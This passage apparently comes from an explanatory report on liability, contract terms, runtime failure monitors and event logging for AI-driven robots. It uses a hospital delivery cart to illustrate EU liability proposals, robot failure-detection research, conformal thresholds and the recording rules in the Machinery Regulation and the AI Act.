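*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, tied liability to control. It defined an operator as whoever controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. A frontend operator is the party that mainly decides on the technology's use, as the hospital does when it sets the cart's routes and hours. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support,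 as the manufacturer does when it sends out updates. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk.

The experts had considered placing this liability on the producer as the cheapest cost avoider, but they observed that the owner decides when and where to use the machine and would pay for the producer's insurance through the price anyway. They thought strict liability was suitable for delivery robots above a certain weight and speed in places where other people are at risk, but perhaps not for stationary robots in confined areas. The hospital cart resembles the delivery robots because visitors use the same corridors. It is harder to say whether the hospital or the manufacturer has more control over the cart, and the experts wanted legislators to settle such questions in advance.

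The report also set out separate duties of care for operators and producers. Operators should choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. Producers should design and describe their products so that operators can do this, and should also monitor the products after sale. For example, a hospital would struggle to monitor a cart if the manual didn't explain its warning lights.

The experts' proposal for "logging by design" would require producers to equip products to record their operation where such records are typically essential for establishing what went wrong. The duty would depend on cost, risk and privacy. The experts wanted logs in self-driving cars but not in talking dolls, because a doll's log would have to include children's conversations. If the log was missing or the defendant withheld it, a court would presume that it would have proved the victim's point, unless the defendant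 could show otherwise. A hospital that had to pay only because the cart kept no log could recover the money from the manufacturer. This division of the cost is sensible because fitting a recorder at the factory is much cheaper than adding one later.

The experts also addressed the case of a patient who can show that either the model or the cart caused an injury, but not which. If the model and cart form one commercial and technological unit, for example because the firms market them together, the patient could claim the full sum from either firm.

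A year later, the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law. The draft attached to its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), kept the distinction between the two kinds of operator but made them jointly liable. A victim could claim full compensation from either, and the operators would then divide it according to their degrees of control. However, a backend operator that was also the producer would come under product liability law instead. For the hospital cart, that would probably take the manufacturer out of the scheme. The distinction would have mattered more where a separate firm ran the navigation service.

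The draft rewarded monitoring by letting operators of AI systems not listed as high-risk escape liability if they proved that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. A recital added that a court should presume careful operation if the operator had actually and regularly monitored the system and notified the manufacturer of possible irregularities. The condition about updates is less convincing, because an update can introduce a fault, and a careful hospital might want to try it on two carts first.

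Neither scheme became law. The Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have eased the burden of proof for victims and let courts request evidence from AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Some of the experts' ideas survived elsewhere, for example in the AI Act's logging rules and the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024.

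*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems on the basis that one operator should be clearly responsible. The patient would not have to work out what each of the four firms contributed, though the firms would still have to do so among themselves.

### Contract terms that would close the gaps

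No general EU rule divides monitoring work according to what each party controls, so the parties have to settle much of it in their contracts. For the hospital cart, the following terms would fill most of the gaps.

| Parties | Term | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier and manufacturer | The supplier discloses known failure modes and corrects serious faults throughout the cart's expected life | Models without support |
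| Model supplier and manufacturer | The manufacturer sends back data from failures, with faces blurred | The supplier's lack of data from use |
| Manufacturer and hospital | Carts report faults, hours and software versions every night; technicians collect the same data from offline carts at each service visit | Offline robots and silent contracts |
| Manufacturer and hospital | The hospital reports near misses and building changes; the manufacturer warns it of faults found elsewhere | Each side's partial view |
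| Integrator and hospital | The integrator documents every connection and repeats its tests when lifts, doors or the network change | Closed interfaces and changes after handover |
| Manufacturer and hospital | The hospital names the buyer of a used cart, and the manufacturer registers the new operator | Resale |
| Manufacturer, hospital and an independent custodian | The custodian stores the software, model and documentation and releases them if the manufacturer fails | Insolvency |

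The nightly report is probably the least demanding of these terms and one of the most useful. Detecting the doubled fault rate took only the number of faults, the hours and the software version, none of which requires images of patients. A hospital that refuses to share video can therefore still contribute to the pooled count.

Storing the software with a custodian is of limited help, because a hospital that receives a trained model and its code probably has nobody who can maintain them. The hospitals would have to hire a firm together. The contract should also state what happens if they can't find a firm, for instance that the carts run at reduced speed for six months and then go out of service.

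A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to change the manufacturer's standard terms. Patients don't sign these contracts. If the manufacturer and the hospital both want to save money, they can agree to drop the nightly report, and only a statutory duty would stop them.

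## How does a robot detect that it is failing?

A cart's nightly report can include only the faults its software has detected. An emergency stop is easy to detect, but a cart may mistake a reflection for a corridor even when all its components are working. Detecting this kind of failure requires a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the robot is failing or about to fail.

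A monitor's detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal runs in which it does so. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because one that always raises an alarm detects every failure but has a false alarm rate of 100%. Timing also matters, since an alarm raised after a robot has hit a patient is too late to protect them.

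### Hardware and timing checks

The simplest monitors check the robot's hardware. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists overheating, unstable voltage, worn-out parts and flipped memory bits among the faults that can affect AI systems. An alarm set at a fixed temperature or voltage detects some of these. A flipped bit is harder to detect because the computer may keep running with a wrong number in the learned model, although error-correcting memory repairs many such errors.

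Sensors can also fail gradually. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a drifting sensor may keep producing plausible values while the safety margin shrinks. Comparing two sensors catches some of this drift. If the cart's wheel readings give a distance of 10 metres and the laser scanner gives 9, a wheel may be slipping or the scanner may be wrong. The comparison does not help if both readings are wrong for the same reason, such as a faulty shared clock.

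A correct command can also arrive too late. A cart moving at one metre per second that acts on an image half a second old is already half a metre past where the image was taken. The same survey therefore recommends a maximum age for data and an expiry time for commands, and it examines the slowest responses as well as the average. A watchdog is a timer that the main program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and a separate circuit can apply the brakes.

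These checks are cheap and fast and need no training data, but an engineer has to think of each fault beforehand.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor looks for distribution shift by measuring how much the robot's current input differs from the inputs in successful runs.

One method is random network distillation. Engineers take a neural network with random, fixed parameters and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The second network learns to match the first only on familiar data, so the gap between their outputs tends to grow when the input is unfamiliar. The monitor uses this gap as its score.

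Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine such scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their own score, logpZO, comes from a model that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations land further from the centre of the bell than familiar ones, so the distance from the centre is the score. Neither method needs examples of failure, which are expensive to stage and too varied to collect completely.

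The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The researchers also changed the conditions, for instance by moving a camera 10 cm during a run or replacing the usual cleaning towel with a green one. The best-performing scores reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal runs without an alarm, so tossing a coin would achieve 50%. These figures somewhat overstate what a manufacturer could expect, because they use the best-performing score for each test, while a manufacturer has to choose one in advance. LogpZO was the most consistent score, and its alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished.

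An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, had two simulated robots close the lids of boxes with unfamiliar dimensions. The robots succeeded in 41% of runs, but three detectors based on similarity to familiar observations raised an alarm in every successful run. In a hospital, such a detector might raise alarms throughout December because of Christmas decorations, even if the cart drove past them without difficulty.

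### Plans that contradict each other

Agia and colleagues proposed checking whether a robot's successive plans agree. Many learned policies, the models that turn observations into actions, plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Suppose a cart plans eight steps, takes two and plans another eight. Both plans cover the next six steps. If the plans keep switching between passing a bed on the left and on the right, the cart may hit the bed.

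The method, called STAC, samples many plans each time and compares the two sets statistically. Comparing just two plans would be misleading, because left and right may both be good routes and the policy may choose between them at random. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the sets agree. STAC adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the box-closing task, it detected 99% of failures in tests that mainly produced erratic behaviour, with a false alarm rate of 6%.

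Agia and colleagues describe the computation needed to sample plans as negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 sampled plans, compared with at most 0.04 seconds for logpZO. A cart moving at one metre per second would travel 1.45 metres while STAC ran and at most 4 centimetres while logpZO ran. Fewer samples would make STAC faster but less reliable.

The running total also has a weakness, because failed runs often last longer and so build up larger totals anyway. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that running totals detected failures mainly through this extra length, which made the alarms late. Adding up only the most recent steps gave earlier warnings. But a running total can detect a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run, which was one reason Agia and colleagues chose it.

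### Judging progress from video

A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In a simulated task where two robots had to cover an object, STAC detected only 12% of such failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, which processes images and text. They gave it the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked it whether the robot was failing.

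OpenAI's GPT-4o needed video to detect failures well in the box-closing task. From single images, it reported a failure in every successful run, but with video its false alarm rate fell to 9%. The best model also depended on the task. In the covering task, GPT-4o had a false alarm rate of 95%, compared with 16% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the box-closing task Claude did worse, at 65%. A manufacturer would have to test the model on its own robot, since good results on one task are weak evidence that it will do well on another.

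GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for the cart to travel 14 metres. That delay is acceptable when the cart is stuck but far too long when it is heading for a patient. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are probably faster and more accurate.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A robot that follows spoken instructions may receive a new task at any time, so training a separate monitor for each task is impractical. *SAFE* (2025) addresses this problem for vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. According to the paper, these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at unfamiliar ones.

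The method uses the values that the policy computes in its last layer before choosing an action. When the researchers plotted these values, those from failing runs on different tasks clustered in the same region. In one run, the values moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a small network, with one or two layers, to turn the values into a failure score. They trained it on complete runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong.

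They tested the detector on several policies in simulation and on a real robot arm with 13 tasks. For each real task they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs, and they kept three tasks out of the training data. On unseen simulated tasks, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. Chance would give 50%. The improvement is modest. The measure also covers all thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect at a given setting.

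The method adds less than a millisecond of computation per step, which is fast enough for a moving robot. However, it needs recorded failures, which are harder to collect when a failure could injure a patient than when the robot only drops a pot. It also needs access to the policy's internal values, which a manufacturer that buys a closed model may not have.

### Combining monitors

Agia and colleagues combined STAC with the vision-language model in a monitor called Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either does. They tested it on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair into position.

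Römer and colleagues took the opposite approach with FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the robot's plans are also uncertain. It measures uncertainty by sampling many plans and calculating their entropy, which is low if the plans fall into a few clear groups, such as left and right, and high if they are scattered. The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They ran tests under normal conditions and with changes to the shapes or starting positions of objects.

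| Monitor | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | Real chair, 10 successful and 10 failed runs | 80% | 10% | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o alone | Same | 90% | 0% | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel | Same | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | Five tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | Same | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |
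| FIPER's two scores, alarm if either is high | Same, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% of the maximum run length |

Sentinel detected more failures than either of its parts did alone, but it was tested on only ten failures. A monitor that detects ten out of ten failures could still miss about a quarter of all failures, by the same formula that gave a bound of 26% for ten hospitals.

Raising an alarm when either detector does also adds false alarms. In the box-closing test, the two detectors had false alarm rates of 6% and 9% separately, and 13% combined. This is tolerable when both detectors rarely raise false alarms, but combining FIPER's two scores this way would interrupt 95% of successful runs. FIPER avoids most of these interruptions by requiring both scores to be high, but it therefore misses failures that raise only one of them.

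The alarm times in the table count from the start of the run, so they do not show how long before any damage the alarm came. In *SAFE*, people marked when each failure happened or when someone should have intervened. In some tests, the detector was already accurate before that moment. This comparison is more useful for a designer who has to know whether an alarm leaves the robot enough time to brake.

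These robots all manipulated objects, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the same monitors would work on a cart in a crowded corridor.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these learned monitors raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is conformal prediction, which limits the false alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

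Suppose the manufacturer has *n* successful runs and notes the highest score in each. It ranks these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one ranked *k* as the threshold. If another successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ends up in one of the *n* + 1 − *k* positions above *k*. Ignoring ties, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

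(*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1)

To keep this at or below a chosen rate α, *k* must be at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α). The manufacturer rounds this up to a whole number:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 successful runs and α = 0.05, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. The new run causes a false alarm only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a 5% probability. Because the calculation uses the highest score in each run, the 5% applies to the whole run, not to each moment. STAC's total never falls, so its highest score is the final one. Xu and colleagues instead let the threshold vary during the run, because normal scores rise and fall as the task proceeds.

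Limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs. Agia and colleagues had only ten for the real chair. Even with the threshold set at the highest of those ten scores, the lowest false alarm limit they could guarantee would be 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs that the manufacturer might have collected. With a single set of 99 runs, the true false alarm rate has about a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%.

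Conformal prediction gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but detect only about 5% of failures. Limiting missed failures as well would require a representative sample of failed runs, which is hard to obtain for an AI-based robot because some of the most important failures have not been seen yet.

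The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, because a new run is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If dim lighting raises all the scores, far more than 5% of normal runs may cause alarms. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, thresholds set in familiar conditions flagged most runs in changed conditions, and for some scores almost every successful run caused an alarm. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable. In simulation, however, the thresholds still worked well after the camera had moved.

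FIPER had a similar problem. Römer and colleagues set its stricter threshold for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the measured rate was 16%. The changed conditions probably explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that they used the same runs to train the monitor and to set the threshold, which their proof does not allow.

Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions can help, but someone first has to notice the change and collect those runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses contrast sets to train and calibrate the kind of detector in *SAFE*, with the aim of making it more robust to such changes without altering the robot's policy. In machine learning, contrast sets are usually groups of examples with small, deliberate differences.

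An update to the cart's steering model also calls for a new threshold. A large fleet can complete 99 trips within minutes, but someone has to check that every trip was successful. If a cart brushed a patient and nobody noticed, the manufacturer would be basing the threshold partly on a failed trip.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet carries out 10,000 tasks a day and ten of them fail. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise

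- 0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms, and
- 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 false alarms.

About 1.8% of the monitor's alarms would be real, compared with about 95% in a laboratory test with equal numbers of successful and failed runs. Test results can therefore make a monitor seem far more useful than it will be in a hospital where failures are rare.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. The conformal formula needs at least about 1,100 successful runs to set a limit that low, which is feasible for a fleet of this size. The greater difficulty is that a higher threshold also misses more failures. At the rates Römer and colleagues measured, FIPER's sensitive threshold would produce about nine true alarms and 3,500 false ones a day, while the stricter one would produce about seven true alarms and 1,600 false ones.

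A second monitor could check each alarm. If it also had a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about eight true alarms and 25 false ones would remain. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same strange lighting may affect both monitors.

Another solution is to respond to most alarms in a way that barely delays the work. If a cart slows down for five seconds after each alarm, 500 false alarms a day add up to about 42 minutes of slower driving across the whole fleet. Calling a technician 500 times would take much more time, and the technician would probably soon stop taking the calls seriously.

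### What must follow an alarm

An alarm only prevents harm if something happens in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and who is responsible for resolving the problem. For the hospital cart, part of such a plan might look like this, with invented values:

| Condition | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who resolves it |
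|---|---|---|---|
| The laser scanner sends data | No message for 0.1 seconds | Start braking within another 0.1 seconds | The safety controller brakes; a hospital technician inspects the scanner |
| The camera images look familiar | Score above the conformal threshold | Halve the speed within 0.3 seconds | The cart's software; the remote supervisor if the score stays high for a minute |
| The cart is making progress | No movement towards its destination for two minutes | Move aside and call for help within 30 seconds | The remote supervisor, or a named nurse if the connection fails |

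The time available to detect a failure depends on the robot's speed, its braking and its distance from the hazard. Suppose a patient steps out one metre in front of a cart moving at one metre per second, and the cart can decelerate at one metre per second squared. Braking takes half a metre, which leaves half a second to detect the danger and apply the brakes. LogpZO's computing time of 0.04 seconds is well within that limit, although its score may take several steps to rise. STAC with 256 sampled plans is too slow, as is a vision-language model that takes 14 seconds.

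Protection against collisions therefore has to work automatically on the robot itself. The survey recommends that this protection be independent of the learned model, that the model be unable to override it, and that it keep working when the network is down. People are better suited to decisions that allow more time, such as whether a cart that has stopped twice at the same door may continue. The survey also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts may cause further wear or contact. A stopped robot should resume only after the cause is resolved and an authorized person has approved the restart.

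An alarm can also help improve the model if the robot stores enough data about the alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method for tracing failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them most. A model supplier could use this to find misleading demonstrations and retrain the model without them.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is usually a good response for a cart on a level floor. But a walking robot may be shifting its weight towards where its foot will land next. If its motors freeze at that moment, it can fall, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid. It may have to finish the step and reach a stable stance before stopping.

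A robot that lifts patients could drop one if it loses power halfway between a bed and a chair, unless brakes hold its joints. Even with brakes, it can't leave the patient hanging for long, so it may have to lower them onto the nearest suitable surface. A robot whose arm is pressing someone against a wall has to release the pressure, because freezing in place would keep that person trapped.

Engineers call the safest state that a robot can reach after a failure its minimum-risk condition. The designer must choose one for each task and check that the robot can reach it with the parts that still work. The patient lift needs enough battery power to lower its load, so the designer should make it reserve that power before it starts lifting. For the same reason, the survey recommends that a robot accept a task only if it has enough resources to finish it and to recover safely if something fails.

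The choice can be difficult even for the cart. If it is blocking a lift, rolling aside is usually better than staying put. But if its laser scanner has failed, the cart might roll into someone, and blocking the lift may be the smaller risk. A camera or a second scanner would give the cart another way to detect people, if the backup doesn't share the first scanner's fault.

After some failures, a robot can keep working with reduced abilities. A cart with a dirty camera could run at half speed and stay out of the lifts until someone cleans the lens. The designer should set these limits in advance and test the cart within them, because driving more slowly does not make every task safe.

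### How monitors fail

Monitors are also software and can break down. Lin and Zhang list silent failure, undetected drift and alert fatigue among the typical faults of monitoring systems. Silent failure is particularly hard to notice because a crashed monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as a day without problems. The monitor could send a signal every second, so that a watchdog can respond if the signal stops. This would reveal a crash but not a badly chosen threshold. To detect a bad threshold, the manufacturer could replay a recorded failure every night and check that the monitor still raises an alarm.

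A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. FIPER and the detector in *SAFE* both use features that the robot's policy computes from camera images. If those features are almost the same for a mirrored door as for an ordinary corridor, the monitor's score may stay low. STAC could miss the problem too, because a cart that keeps planning to drive into the mirror has consistent plans. A pressure-sensitive bumper doesn't use the camera or the learned model, so it would still work, but only once the cart had touched something.

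A monitor that receives the right data may still rely on the wrong part of it. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score might detect dropped objects well but miss failures visible only in the images. A monitor that runs in the cloud also stops working when the cart enters a basement without a network connection.

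The monitor raises no alarm for the failures it misses, so the manufacturer has to find them another way, for example by comparing the alarms with complaints from the wards. If nurses report ten collisions in a month and the monitor raised an alarm for six of them, it probably detects about 60% of collisions. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten cases, and it will be too high if nurses are more likely to report a collision when the cart has also raised an alarm.

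## What should a robot record, and who may read the record?

Suppose a nurse reports that a cart rolled over a patient's foot and that its monitor raised no alarm. To find out why, an investigator needs an event log, a stored record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, and of its software versions. For the seconds around the accident, the log might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Entry |
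|---|---|
| 14:32:07.0 | Camera image with a foot 1.2 metres ahead |
| 14:32:07.1 | Steering model's output: corridor free |
| 14:32:07.1 | Runtime monitor's score: 0.31 (alarm threshold 0.50) |
| 14:32:07.2 | Command: continue at 1 metre per second |
| 14:32:08.2 | Bumper: contact |
| 14:32:08.3 | Command: brake |
| 14:32:09.0 | Stop button: pressed |
| 14:32:09.3 | Wheel speed: zero |

In this case, the model missed a foot visible in the image, and the monitor classified the image as familiar, so the model supplier should examine the training data. If the model had detected the foot but the cart had still been commanded to continue, the fault would probably be in the manufacturer's planning software. If the cart had commanded the brakes at 14:32:07.2 and the wheels had kept turning, a mechanic should inspect the brakes. A log of only the speed and the moment of contact would not be enough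 to tell whether the model or the planning software was at fault.

The log also has to identify the versions of the model, the monitor and the map. If the supplier updated the model two nights earlier, an engineer can compare how the old and new versions process the stored image. The engineer needs the image itself because the model can't be rerun from its output. The entry for the stop button matters too, since a nurse who stops the robot quickly can hide a weak automatic response.

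These entries are useful only if their times agree. Mitrevski and colleagues, who built a recorder for hospital transport robots, stored each item with its own timestamp or, if it had none, with the recorder's local time. Local time can mislead because an image that takes 0.3 seconds to reach the recorder is dated that much too late, when the cart is already 30 centimetres closer to the foot. The cart needs half a metre to brake, so it would appear to have had 0.4 seconds to react when it had 0.7.

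### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. "Ethical" here refers to accountability, and the box does not make moral decisions.

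Later work treated the recorder as one part of a wider investigation. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield and colleagues imagine a neighbour finding an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving. A log could show whether it failed to detect this or detected it but didn't call. The log probably wouldn't show why she fell, so investigators would also have to talk to her, her family and the people who set up the robot.

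A draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, followed in 2022. It covers sensor data, movements and control decisions, and is meant for near misses as well as accidents. The recorder can be a device or a software module. A common format would let an investigator read logs from different makes without asking each manufacturer for a decoder. But the standard is a proposal that manufacturers don't have to follow.

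ROPOD, the hospital project of Mitrevski and colleagues, ran into more practical problems. The researchers wanted a recorder with its own power supply, so that it would keep working if the robot's battery failed. Their prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, with a database on a memory card. To save space, its filters could ignore changes that seemed insignificant, and engineers could limit how often it recorded each signal. But an investigator may later need a value that the filters ignored. The researchers had tested the recorder only in a laboratory imitation of the hospital, and they still needed long trials on site to find out how much storage it would take.

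Most of that storage goes on video. Suppose a cart has four cameras that each produce 4 megabits per second. In an 18-hour day, they fill about 130 gigabytes. Two hundred other values, such as wheel speeds and commands, take up about 1 gigabyte a day if the cart records each one ten times a second in 8 bytes. The cart could keep a year of these values in about the same space as three days of video.

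A common compromise is to overwrite old video but save the minute around each alarm, stop or contact, which takes 120 megabytes. This works badly for failures that the monitor misses, because nothing triggers a save. If the cart overwrites its video after three days, a nurse who reports Friday's near miss on Tuesday is too late. A button on the cart that saves the last few minutes would help, if the staff know about it.

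### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires two kinds of record, one of which is a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must be available for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine's software or settings, since a related rule requires the machine to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software. The log would therefore record a technician's change to the cart's braking software, but it might not record a nurse pressing the stop button.

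The other record covers only the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. It applies to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. The machine must keep this data for one year after collecting it. If a conventional laser scanner protects people from collisions and the learned model only chooses the route, the model's decisions may fall outside the record, even if a poor route contributed to an accident.

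Under the regulation, both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses therefore give an injured patient, the hospital or an insurer no right to read the records. They also don't require the manufacturer to search them for new faults. In a recital, European Union legislators added that traceability data should comply with confidentiality rules "to protect manufacturers", without mentioning patients or operators.

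It is less clear whether "exclusively" also bars a manufacturer from using the same data to correct a fault. The more sensible reading is that the word limits why the law requires recording, because a ban on learning from safety data would work against a regulation meant to protect people. A literal reading, however, might bar this use. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a manufacturer can reduce the doubt by keeping a separate log for maintenance and fault-finding, on terms agreed with the hospital. Courts can order disclosure under other rules.

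The one-year period is also short for anyone who is hurt. If a patient first consults a lawyer 13 months after the accident, the cart may already have deleted its record of that day's decisions. The tracing log would still show an earlier upload of the safety software, but not what the software did.

Manufacturers are still waiting for some of the technical details. In April 2026, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), many position papers included requests to delay the rules on control systems and on protecting software from corruption. The Commission replied that it did not foresee a delay. The minutes give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, a standard on these rules. iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft standard, *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists the tracing log among the draft's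 subjects.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in November the Commission released a provisional chapter of its official guide, and that this chapter covers the tracing log. The official guide's editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. Those drafts matter for the one-year record, although the official guide will not be binding.

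### Is a model that no longer learns "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". If the term covers only machines that keep learning in use, very few robots will have to keep the one-year record, because most learned models in machines, including the one in the hospital cart, have fixed parameters between updates.

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. It says a network that stopped learning after training is still self-evolving, because its behaviour came from learning and can be hard to predict. A recital partly supports this argument. It justifies outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems by their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a fixed network can have all of these features. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain business if more machines needed them.

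The wording fits the narrow reading better. The regulation refers to safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing if every use of machine learning qualified. The duty to assess the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour also makes little sense for a model that stays the same. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that an object-recognition model trained once offline isn't adaptive under the AI Act, whose definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment. This supports the narrow reading only indirectly, because the AI Act is a different law and uses a different word.

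Another recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A fixed network seems to meet the first condition but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its responses. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, places this software at one extreme and software that learns and carries out open-ended functions at the other, with many gradations in between. The cart would fall between these extremes.

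The bodies that will assess such machines haven't settled the matter either. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) say that an assessor has to examine only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine, but they don't define "self-evolving".

The narrow reading probably fits the text better, but it produces a poor result, because an investigator has as much reason to ask why a fixed model failed to detect a foot as why a changing one did. A manufacturer that keeps the decision record for both kinds of model complies under either reading, and the record takes up little space. Outside assessment costs more, so manufacturers will probably keep arguing about that requirement.

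### The AI Act and road vehicles

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, support the provider's post-market monitoring and allow deployers to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

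For machinery such as the cart, these articles will apply only indirectly. The Commission must write AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP. A commentary on the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the provisions that must be carried over, which include Article 19 and the section containing Article 12, but not Article 26. The manufacturer will therefore have a duty to keep logs, but the hospital may not get one from the provisions carried over. The Commission will also have to reconcile logs meant for monitoring with logs that exist "exclusively" for authorities.

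Road traffic law covers access in more detail. EU law requires new cars to have event data recorders, which store values such as speed and braking from just before, during and just after a collision. Authorities may use this data only for accident research and analysis, a limit that resembles the one in the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read it.

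Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to what an injured patient would want. A car with an automated driving function must record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. After an accident, the owner must have the data sent to anyone who needs it to pursue or contest a claim.

| Rule | What the log contains | Minimum or set period | Who may use it |
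|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | An authority checking conformity |
| Machinery Regulation, decision record | Safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | One year | An authority checking conformity |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Six months or more | The provider, and authorities on request |
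| AI Act, Article 26(6) | The same logs, if the deployer controls them | Six months or more | The deployer, and authorities on request |
| German Road Traffic Act | Changes of control, requests to take over, faults | Six months, or three years after an accident | Authorities, and people with a claim |

The hospital can also request the cart's data under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act gives anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product a right to the data that the product generates and the manufacturer can readily obtain. They can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent engineer. Manufacturers can demand protection for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data. Patients can't rely on this right because they don't own, rent or lease the cart.

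### When the manufacturer holds the decisive data

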